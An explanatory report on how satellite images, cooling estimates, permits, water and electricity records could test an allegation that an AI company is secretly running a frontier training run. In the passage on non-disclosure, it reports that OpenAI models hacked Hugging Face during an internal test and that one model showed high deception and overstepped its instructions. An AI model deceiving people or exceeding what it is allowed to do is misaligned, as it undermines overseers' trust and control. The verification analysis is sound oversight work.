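# Physical and commercial evidence of an undisclosed frontier AI training run

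## What a training run requires and what an outsider would have to show

An AI training run is one continuous effort to produce or substantially improve a model by adjusting its parameters on many chips. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Computing on that scale leaves traces outside the company that pays for it, such as buildings, cooling equipment, permits, electricity use, chip deliveries and cloud contracts. Researchers already use these traces to estimate how much computing capacity the leading AI companies have. The traces might also help outsiders check an insider's allegation that a company is secretly training a very large model.

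A frontier training run is one near the largest scale then in use by the leading companies. Anyone alleging that a company conducted one secretly needs to specify whether the company merely made no public announcement, kept the run from a regulator, or kept it from its own board or most of its staff. The physical traces are alike in all three cases, because the chips draw the same power whoever knows about them. The cases differ in which record an investigator checks the traces against (press releases, regulatory filings or internal documents) and in how much a gap in that record matters. Companies ordinarily don't issue press releases about models still in development, but failing to submit a regulatory filing may be a breach of the law if the law required one.

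### Training, inference and experiments

A model's parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first stage, the chips run batches of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this step many times. Because the chips share the work of each step, they have to exchange results before starting the next, and their power use falls while they do so. This rise and fall, about once a second, is the training cadence. It averages out over an hour, and at that resolution *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training to a large and fairly steady industrial load, with thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for several days to several months.

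Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The model's parameters stay fixed, and one user's request does not depend on another's, so the chips across a facility do not have to work in step. Demand varies with use, in daily and weekly patterns. Inference differs from training much more in its pattern of electricity use over time than in the amount it uses. Mughees and colleagues describe the absolute power requirements of the two as comparable, and the same chips can often do either.

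Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model must generate a very large number of outputs, which is the same operation as inference. A facility running reinforcement learning may therefore spend much of its time on work that resembles serving customers.

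Developers also test their methods on smaller runs before committing to an expensive one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in a podcast cited by Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure the algorithm is right first. These trials use a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. By its estimate, only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs behind released models, and the rest went to scaling experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI has described spending figures of this kind, which come from press reports, as quite uncertain.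 Still, if the proportion is roughly typical, most of the chips an AI company uses for research are at any moment doing something other than a final run.

### How large a run is

The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it performs. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak. In practice chips wait for data and for one another, so a calculation needs a further term, utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The relation is then:

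duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

4 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip and its share of the server and network equipment draw 1.3 kilowatts, the run needs about 130 megawatts (MW) of IT power, meaning electricity for the computing equipment alone. Over 2,160 hours, that equipment uses about 281 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Cooling and other building loads add to this. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. At a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would draw roughly 156 to 182 MW.

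Mughees and colleagues describe utilisation approaching 80% in training, but this appears to measure how busy the chips are rather than how much of their theoretical arithmetic capacity they use. Using 80% in the formula above would overstate the size of the run by a factor of two.

A training run's duration matters as much as its chip count and is harder to see from outside. Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same total computation, so a chip count alone can't establish how much compute a run used. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been growing longer by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

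Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting the energy that reaches a data center into an approximate number of FLOP, but they caution that this coarse measurement may catch only large violations. Under the example's assumptions, one kilowatt-hour of IT energy supports about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. With chips twice as efficient, the same 281 GWh would support a training run twice as large. If the chips had spent the quarter serving customers, none of that energy would have gone to training.

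The example uses about three-fifths as much compute as the largest known run listed by Epoch AI, which produced xAI's Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This comparison is limited because Epoch AI's counts of models above a given size rely on publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate, which leaves out undisclosed runs. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Carrying that trend forward from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to December 2026 would give roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about sixteen times the example.

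That extrapolation is uncertain because growth has not been smooth. OpenAI had scaled up training around a hundredfold with each numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 was an exception. A frontier run today could plausibly be anywhere from somewhat larger than the example to more than ten times its size.

### Room for a run inside known facilities

The example run would fit easily into publicly known data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, has about 946 MW of IT power. The example run's 130 MW is about a seventh of that. Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center by this measure in September 2026, but by November a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had passed it, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI infers these figures mostly from visible cooling equipment or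 from the number and type of chips, and about 80% of the time they are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW, so the uncertainty about the site's capacity is larger than the power the example run would need.

A run on the extrapolated trend would use sixteen times the compute of the example. On the same chips and over the same 90 days, it would take 1.6 million H100s and more than 2,000 MW, which exceeds the capacity of any single site now operating. Newer chips would reduce the power needed, and a longer run would need fewer chips. Developers can also combine sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI lists as trained across multiple clusters.

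It is therefore better to compare the run with all the chips a company uses. Analysts measure this total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the following totals for the end of 2025. The last column divides the example's 100,000 chips by the median.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Share the example run would take |
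|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 16% |

OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, so the example run would have taken about a ninth of the research half. Any of the five could have absorbed it without a new building. A run of 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have taken nearly all the computing OpenAI had at the time. The fleets have grown since, and OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its spending on computing in 2026, but a run of that size would still displace a great deal of other work. An investigator therefore has less reason to expect physical signs of a modest run than of a very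 large one, which would be harder to accommodate unnoticed.

### Six claims that evidence might support

People who discuss evidence of this kind can easily slide from one claim to another. It helps to separate six:

1. A site exists.
2. It has enough capacity for the alleged run.
3. It is operating.
4. A particular company uses it.
5. The company is training a model there.
6. That training is the alleged run.

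Satellite images and permits are mainly evidence of a site's existence and capacity. Even showing how much of that capacity is in use takes more evidence, because Epoch AI's figures describe the power a facility can draw, and a facility does not always run at full capacity.

The company that owns a data center may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, whose AI arm owns Colossus 2, also now rents out part of its data center capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. An observer who proved that a SpaceX data center was running at full capacity might still not know whose model it was running.

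It is difficult to establish that a site is being used for training. Epoch AI defines AI data centers as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models, and one facility may do all three at once for several users. Wasil and colleagues, who study arms-control-style agreements on AI, treat unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, since an unauthorised run can take place in a known facility. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also separate locating chips from verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large run. They judge that classifying a chip's work from its power consumption is likely difficult against a well-resourced state, though it could be feasible, especially if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

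Checking the insider's allegation is a harder task than either of those papers addresses. A treaty inspector needs to know only whether some run exceeds a limit, but someone checking the allegation needs to know whether this company is carrying out this particular run, rather than training a scheduled successor to its current model, running a large experiment or doing a round of reinforcement learning on a model already on sale. A photograph of a cooling tower could not distinguish among these, so in most cases the evidence linking the activity to the alleged run would have to come from documents or people.

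### Weighing a piece of evidence

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should move an observer. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. With invented numbers:

An unusually large chip delivery has a probability of 80% if the allegation is true and 40% if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) multiplies them by 2 and gets 1 to 2 (a 33% chance).

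A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid the evidence. The ratio depends on the claim being tested. Clear images of a busy new data center are far more probable if a large site is operating than if none is, so the ratio for that claim is very large. For the claim that the site houses a particular secret run, the same images may have a ratio barely above 1, because the company would have built the site anyway to serve its customers.

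Non-disclosure is weak evidence of a secret training run. A company secretly training a model would say nothing about it, but companies also say nothing about much of their ordinary work, and the leading ones routinely hold models that the public cannot use. In July 2026, outsiders learned that OpenAI had a "more capable pre-release model" because that model and a second one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test (MacRumors, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety testing of an upcoming model.

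The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The company confirmed it the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do.

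An employee who had told a journalist in mid-September that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model would have been right, but OpenAI would not have been doing anything sinister. If a company stays silent about a secret run 95% of the time, and has some comparable unannounced model in development 90% of the time anyway, the likelihood ratio of its silence is about 1.06. These numbers are again invented, but it is hard to choose realistic ones that would make silence strong evidence.

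## Buildings and cooling equipment seen from above

The chips that train an undisclosed model give off a great deal of heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a public database of AI data centers, describes how analysts estimate computing capacity from such photographs. The early steps of the method are fairly reliable, but the later ones, from electricity to chips, are much less so.

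The heat is conspicuous because companies pack AI chips so closely together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holding 72 chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a non-AI data center. Blowing air across the racks can't remove heat that fast, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the room. Outside, either a cooling tower evaporates some water or an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant. Both have large fans on top, which are the main thing an analyst looks for.

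### Finding, recognising and dating a site

Epoch AI's analysts learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then use images to locate them. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

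*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that ordinary visible-light images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. An insider who could name even a county would therefore save outsiders a great deal of searching.

Three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

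- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a regular row along the side of the building and have no visible fans.
- A substation, which converts grid electricity to a lower voltage, looks in the United States like a grey slab carrying boxes and cables. In China a building often encloses it.

If a building of similar size has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, FAS advises treating it as a probable warehouse. Most of these features are recognisable at 50 centimetres per pixel, but counting the fans on a chiller requires about 30 centimetres or better. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle and OpenAI have one of the largest AI data centers, covers about 3.5 square kilometres. One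 image of the campus might therefore cost from about $50 to more than $1,000, before any minimum order.

A series of images shows when crews clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, which is sharp enough to show the land and buildings but not the equipment. FAS used such a series to check public statements about a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the previous day does show disturbed ground. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. FAS judged the announcement inaccurate, though it allowed that Khazna may have meant something else by the term.

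The Ajman series also includes an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, that shows two fenced construction yards. Someone watching the area would have known that a large project was under way, but nothing in the image identified it as a data center.

It is harder to establish when a building starts operating than when its construction finishes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for a Google campus in Nebraska, counts the first building as operational from April 8, 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody observed the building switching on. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a case where a similar judgement was wrong. Epoch AI had estimated that Abilene reached 600 MW on April 1, 2026, but moved the date to late May after an Oracle post in April implied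 that only about 200 MW was running. A two-month error is small for a construction forecast, but it is most of the 90-day example run.

### From fans to megawatts

Once the analysts have counted the cooling units, they estimate the capacity of each. They fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which relates capacity to the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then apply two formulas:

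IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which means the cooling system must remove somewhat more heat than the computing equipment generates. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is usually a little higher than the annual average because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

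The Omaha campus provides a good check of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document separately lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

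144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling capacity, so their agreement does not test the step from cooling to computing. Since the cooling overhead can't exceed the peak PUE, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's default of 1.2. Epoch AI's entry for the campus lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare towers, or a building designed for hotter chips than it now holds, might explain the gap. In either case, visible cooling is better evidence of the most computing a building could support than of what it contains.

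Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, such as an IT power derived from a known number of chips, its model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference. Only 80% of its IT power estimates fall within the factor of 1.4 given earlier. The analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate on a new kind of site.

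For Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is only about 1.4 times the lowest, but the six differ in quality because some came from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models and others from direct reports. At Colossus, xAI's older site in Memphis, estimates by the same method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expectation of 300 MW.

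Large errors tend to come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it applied its model for cooling towers and obtained an estimate of 1.5 GW. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for a given fan size. The analysts caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a plausible estimate would be harder to notice.

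Analysts using overhead images can also mistake the purpose of a building. In April 2026 an industry expert familiar with Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio told Epoch AI that one tent-like building was not for AI, and that five conventional data centers there were not the ones Meta had refitted with AI chips. Removing these buildings from the count lowered the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

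### From megawatts to chips

To compare a site with an alleged run, an investigator needs its computing capacity as well as its power. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips as follows:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server, and IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the servers. Together they multiply the chip's own power by about 1.74 where Epoch AI has no more specific figure. The analysts then multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and divide by the speed of an H100. The speeds are for operations on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs at about 2 × 10^15 per second, twice the figure in the earlier example.

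In its November 1, 2026 update for Abilene, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a gain of 206 MW of IT power and 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips. That is about 2.04 kilowatts per chip, including its share of other equipment. Each B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the addition came to 255,000 H100-equivalents.

The weak point is the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Unless a company discloses the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its entry for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because the analysts had changed their view of which chips were inside.

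According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips were all difficult to determine from satellite images. Epoch AI's later results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power capacity, but the Wuhu revision somewhat supports their view on chips.

### Sites that images miss

Epoch AI's database covered 13 large sites in the United States when it launched in November 2025. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, or about 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30%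 to 79%.

Despite this rapid progress, around half of the world's AI computing is probably at sites outside the database. Coverage is likely to be better for a frontier run than for AI computing in general, because the analysts prioritize the largest sites. Even so, failing to find a suitable site in the database would be weak evidence that none exists.

Size explains part of the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

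At a tenth of that size, the operator can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At a hundredth, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment resembles an ordinary commercial air conditioner's. There are also more candidates at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

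The main test behind the 10 MW threshold is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that recognises half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't locate the threshold precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities. Their estimates for each size also assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility, and concealment would make detection less certain even for larger ones.

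A search needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If a classifier flagged one in a hundred factories and hospitals as data centers, a search of a whole country would turn up far more false alarms than real data centers.

The example run, at 130 MW, is well above the threshold if it takes place at one site. But a large site can lack obvious cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, though Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

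### What thermal images add

Visible-light images mostly show what a company has installed. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and can show which parts of the installation are warm, and therefore probably running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones. Satellites can also take thermal images, but at lower resolution.

In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. It shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. According to SatVu, it distinguishes the active parts of the facility from the dormant ones. Landsat, a widely used source of thermal images, has a resolution of around 100 metres (SatVu, *High resolution thermal data from space*), so one pixel could cover much of a data center's roof. At 3.5 metres, one of the large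 fans at Omaha would span one or two pixels. That is enough to tell a warm row of towers from a cold one, but counting the fans requires a visible-light image.

The Rockdale site mines bitcoin. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, says that SatVu did not name the facility, but notes that the town has a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms. Bitcoin mining and AI training both turn large amounts of electricity into heat, and an observer can't tell from the heat alone which of them produced it. It would be even harder to distinguish AI training from inference.

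The picture was also about two years old. Payload, a space-industry news site, reported that the HotSat-1 satellite took it before its camera failed. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that its successor began commercial work in June.

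SatVu advertises the images to investors who want to know when a data center starts operating. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (SatVu, 2026) states that the change is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement. *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) reports that an early HotSat-2 image captured activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. The example is encouraging, but it comes from the seller and concerns a refinery rather than a data center. The Rockdale release does not compare the heat in the image with meter readings, so it gives no basis for converting a thermal image into megawatts.

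### Huawei's Horinger campus

Images can help rule out parts of a campus as sites for powerful AI chips, even when the company discloses little. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began with high-resolution pictures of the three zones of a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. The zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but their cooling equipment differs. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no discernible cooling equipment. The roofs in the other zones carried many more units. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it from their analysis.

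That left four buildings that appeared complete, two in the West zone and two in the South. The model estimated their combined IT power capacity at 286 MW, based on their cooling equipment.

The next question was whether the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour appears to hang above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts" beside them. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these signs, together with the state of construction and the presence of parked cars, to date each building:

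| Date | Evidence | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans moving | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; crane over Building 4 and no vapour there | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans moving, cars outside | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans moving | 170 MW |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that Building 2 had passed a completion step, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW |

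The final figure is well below 286 MW because Epoch AI applied a server rack occupancy rate of about 76%. The rate came from a report about the Horinger area, as no image could show how many racks were full.

The chip estimate also depends on other sources. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips arrive four months after they are sold, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

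The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. At the same utilisation as before, the example run would take about 111 days on 81,000 H100-equivalents, 250 days at the low end of the interval and 64 days at the high end. The campus could therefore carry out a run of that size, but an investigator could not say with any confidence whether it could finish it within a particular quarter.

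Each sign of operation also shows only the moment when the image was taken. Moving fans show that some heat needed removing when the satellite passed, but not how much of the capacity was in use. Epoch AI puts average consumption across its database at 60–80% of capacity. Its timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap of almost nine months in which a 90-day run could have begun and ended. More frequent images would help, but FAS notes that new images are harder to obtain than archived ones.

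### The user and the workload

Images can support the first three of the six claims in the previous section. They can give strong evidence that a site exists, good but approximate evidence that it has enough capacity, and some evidence that it is operating.

They are much less useful for the fourth claim, that a particular company uses the site. A distinctive building may point to the company that built it, as one did with Amazon in Mississippi, but rental arrangements are often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of them as speculative. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at a large Chinese site from VNET to ByteDance, and marked that as speculative too.

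Images provide little evidence for the fifth and sixth claims, that the company is training a model there and that this is the alleged run. Cottier and Bye write that Horinger probably serves a range of users and applications, and its fans would run the same way for any of them.

Images may be more useful for testing the details of an allegation. Suppose an insider said that a large run was under way in Horinger's Building 4 in early March 2026. The picture from March 5 shows a crane over the building and no vapour above its new cooling towers, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was not yet operating at full capacity. This evidence would count substantially against the insider's account. An allegation without a building or date is much harder to check against images.

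## Permits, water records and electricity totals

A company that builds a large data center needs land, water, electricity and sometimes its own power plant, and it usually has to get permission or sign a contract for each. The resulting documents can fill gaps that satellite images leave. They may name the company, give a capacity in megawatts, or cover a whole month instead of the moment when a satellite passed. But many of them describe what the company plans or is allowed to use, which can be far more than it actually uses.

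### Planned, contracted and actual use

Planned capacity is what a company intends to build, contracted capacity is what a supplier has agreed to provide, and actual consumption is what a meter measures. Contracted capacity can far exceed consumption, as it does for Microsoft's water supply in West Des Moines, Iowa. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025), the company's agreement with the local utility lets it draw up to 5 million gallons a day, or about 1.8 billion a year. In 2024 its five campuses in the city used 68.5 million gallons. Some gap is expected because the daily limit has to cover the hottest days, but using the limit to estimate annual consumption would give a figure more than 25 times too high.

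Computing contracts raise a similar problem. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts Anthropic's contracted computing at 15 GW as of October 2026, but could match only about 5.9–9.6 GW of it to specific sites. The paper projects that this part will be online in 2028. These figures show roughly how much power Anthropic expects to need, but very little about what the company is running now.

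The main records differ in when they appear and in which kind of figure they contain:

| Record | What it can reveal | When it usually appears | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or development agreement | Company, land, public works | Years before operation | Planned |
| Grid-connection request | Location, megawatts requested | Years before operation | Planned |
| Utility commission filing | New power plants, expected growth in demand | Years before operation | Planned, for many customers together |
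| Building permit | Floor area, cooling and electrical equipment | Before and during construction | Planned |
| Air-quality permit | Number, type and capacity of generators | Normally before installation | Maximum allowed |
| Water agreement | Maximum daily supply | Before operation | Contracted |
| Water and electricity bills | Amount used | Monthly, though rarely public | Actual |

The earliest records are often the best evidence of which company is involved, but they are the least useful for dating its activity. In 2024 West Des Moines approved an agreement with Microsoft for a sixth campus, and a city official expected construction to start in 2026. The city engineer told Wisconsin Public Radio that Microsoft takes 8 to 10 years to finish the three or four buildings on each campus. Outsiders can learn from such an agreement which company is building and where, but not when a 90-day training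 run takes place during a decade of construction.

Grid-connection requests also come early. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and a developer may change its plans or give up in that time. Filings with utility commissions, the state bodies that approve new power plants, are less specific. Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa* reports that MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, proposed an 800 MW solar project and a 518 MW gas plant in 2025 to meet growing demand. The company expected faster growth that year largely because of data centers, but it described its customers as a group.

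Building and air-quality permits contain more engineering detail. A permit document provided the water flow figure that confirmed the cooling estimate for Google's Omaha campus. A list of backup generators gives a rough idea of how much load the operator wants to keep running in a power cut, although operators may install spares.

Bills and meter readings are the most useful of these records and the hardest to obtain. Some bodies refused to disclose data centers' water use to reporters writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, citing confidentiality. Even the supplier may not have an accurate figure. A county in Georgia found that QTS, a data center company, had not been billed for water through one of the two meters at its site. By then QTS had used more than 29 million gallons, according to Fortune (2026). County staff also wrote that the company's use significantly exceeded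 the peak they had approved during planning, whereas in West Des Moines the approved figure was far above actual use.

### GPT-4 and the water supply of West Des Moines

The best-known attempt to connect a training run with a local record concerns OpenAI's GPT-4. *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water into its West Des Moines data centers in July 2022, according to the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works. That was about 6% of all the water used in the utility's district. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

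The article doesn't establish that this was a rise, because it gives no figure for June 2022 or July 2021. The 34% in its title refers to the increase in Microsoft's worldwide water consumption from 2021 to 2022. Microsoft has since revised those numbers, and in its latest environmental data, Microsoft (2026) gives 4,794 megalitres for fiscal year 2021 and 5,329 for fiscal year 2022, an increase of only 11%. In North America, consumption fell by 3%. The comparison also excludes July 2022, because Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30.

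The data centers used cooling water because of hot weather. Microsoft cools them with outside air and evaporates water only when the temperature exceeds 85°F (29.4°C), which happens less than 15% of the year according to Microsoft (2025). The *Iowa Monthly Weather Summary* (2022) gives the state's average daily high that July as 84.8°F, just below the threshold, so the cooling systems may well have drawn water on around half the days of the month. In January they would have drawn almost none, regardless of how heavily the chips were used.

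Heat is a less convincing explanation for any increase over the previous July, because July 2022 was only 0.7°F warmer than normal in Iowa. A small difference can matter near a threshold, but if water use did jump, new buildings or heavier use of the chips would be a more natural explanation. Without the previous July's figure, it is impossible to tell whether water use jumped.

Later figures suggest that 11.5 million gallons is not unusual for a summer month there. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) gives the same number as the monthly maximum for Microsoft's five data centers, though it may be repeating the 2022 figure. Microsoft used 68.5 million gallons in 2024, an average of 13.7 million a month if all of that use fell between May and September. Business Record put Microsoft's share of the utility's monthly pumping at 2% to 7%, a range that includes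 the 6% of July 2022.

These comparisons are imperfect because Microsoft's fourth and fifth data centers had not yet opened in July 2022, so the same amount of water then served fewer buildings. The percentages may also be shares of different totals, which makes the gallons safer to compare. The 2022 figures imply that the district used about 192 million gallons that July, while the 2024 figures imply an average of 218 million a month for the year, even though lawn watering should push July use above average.

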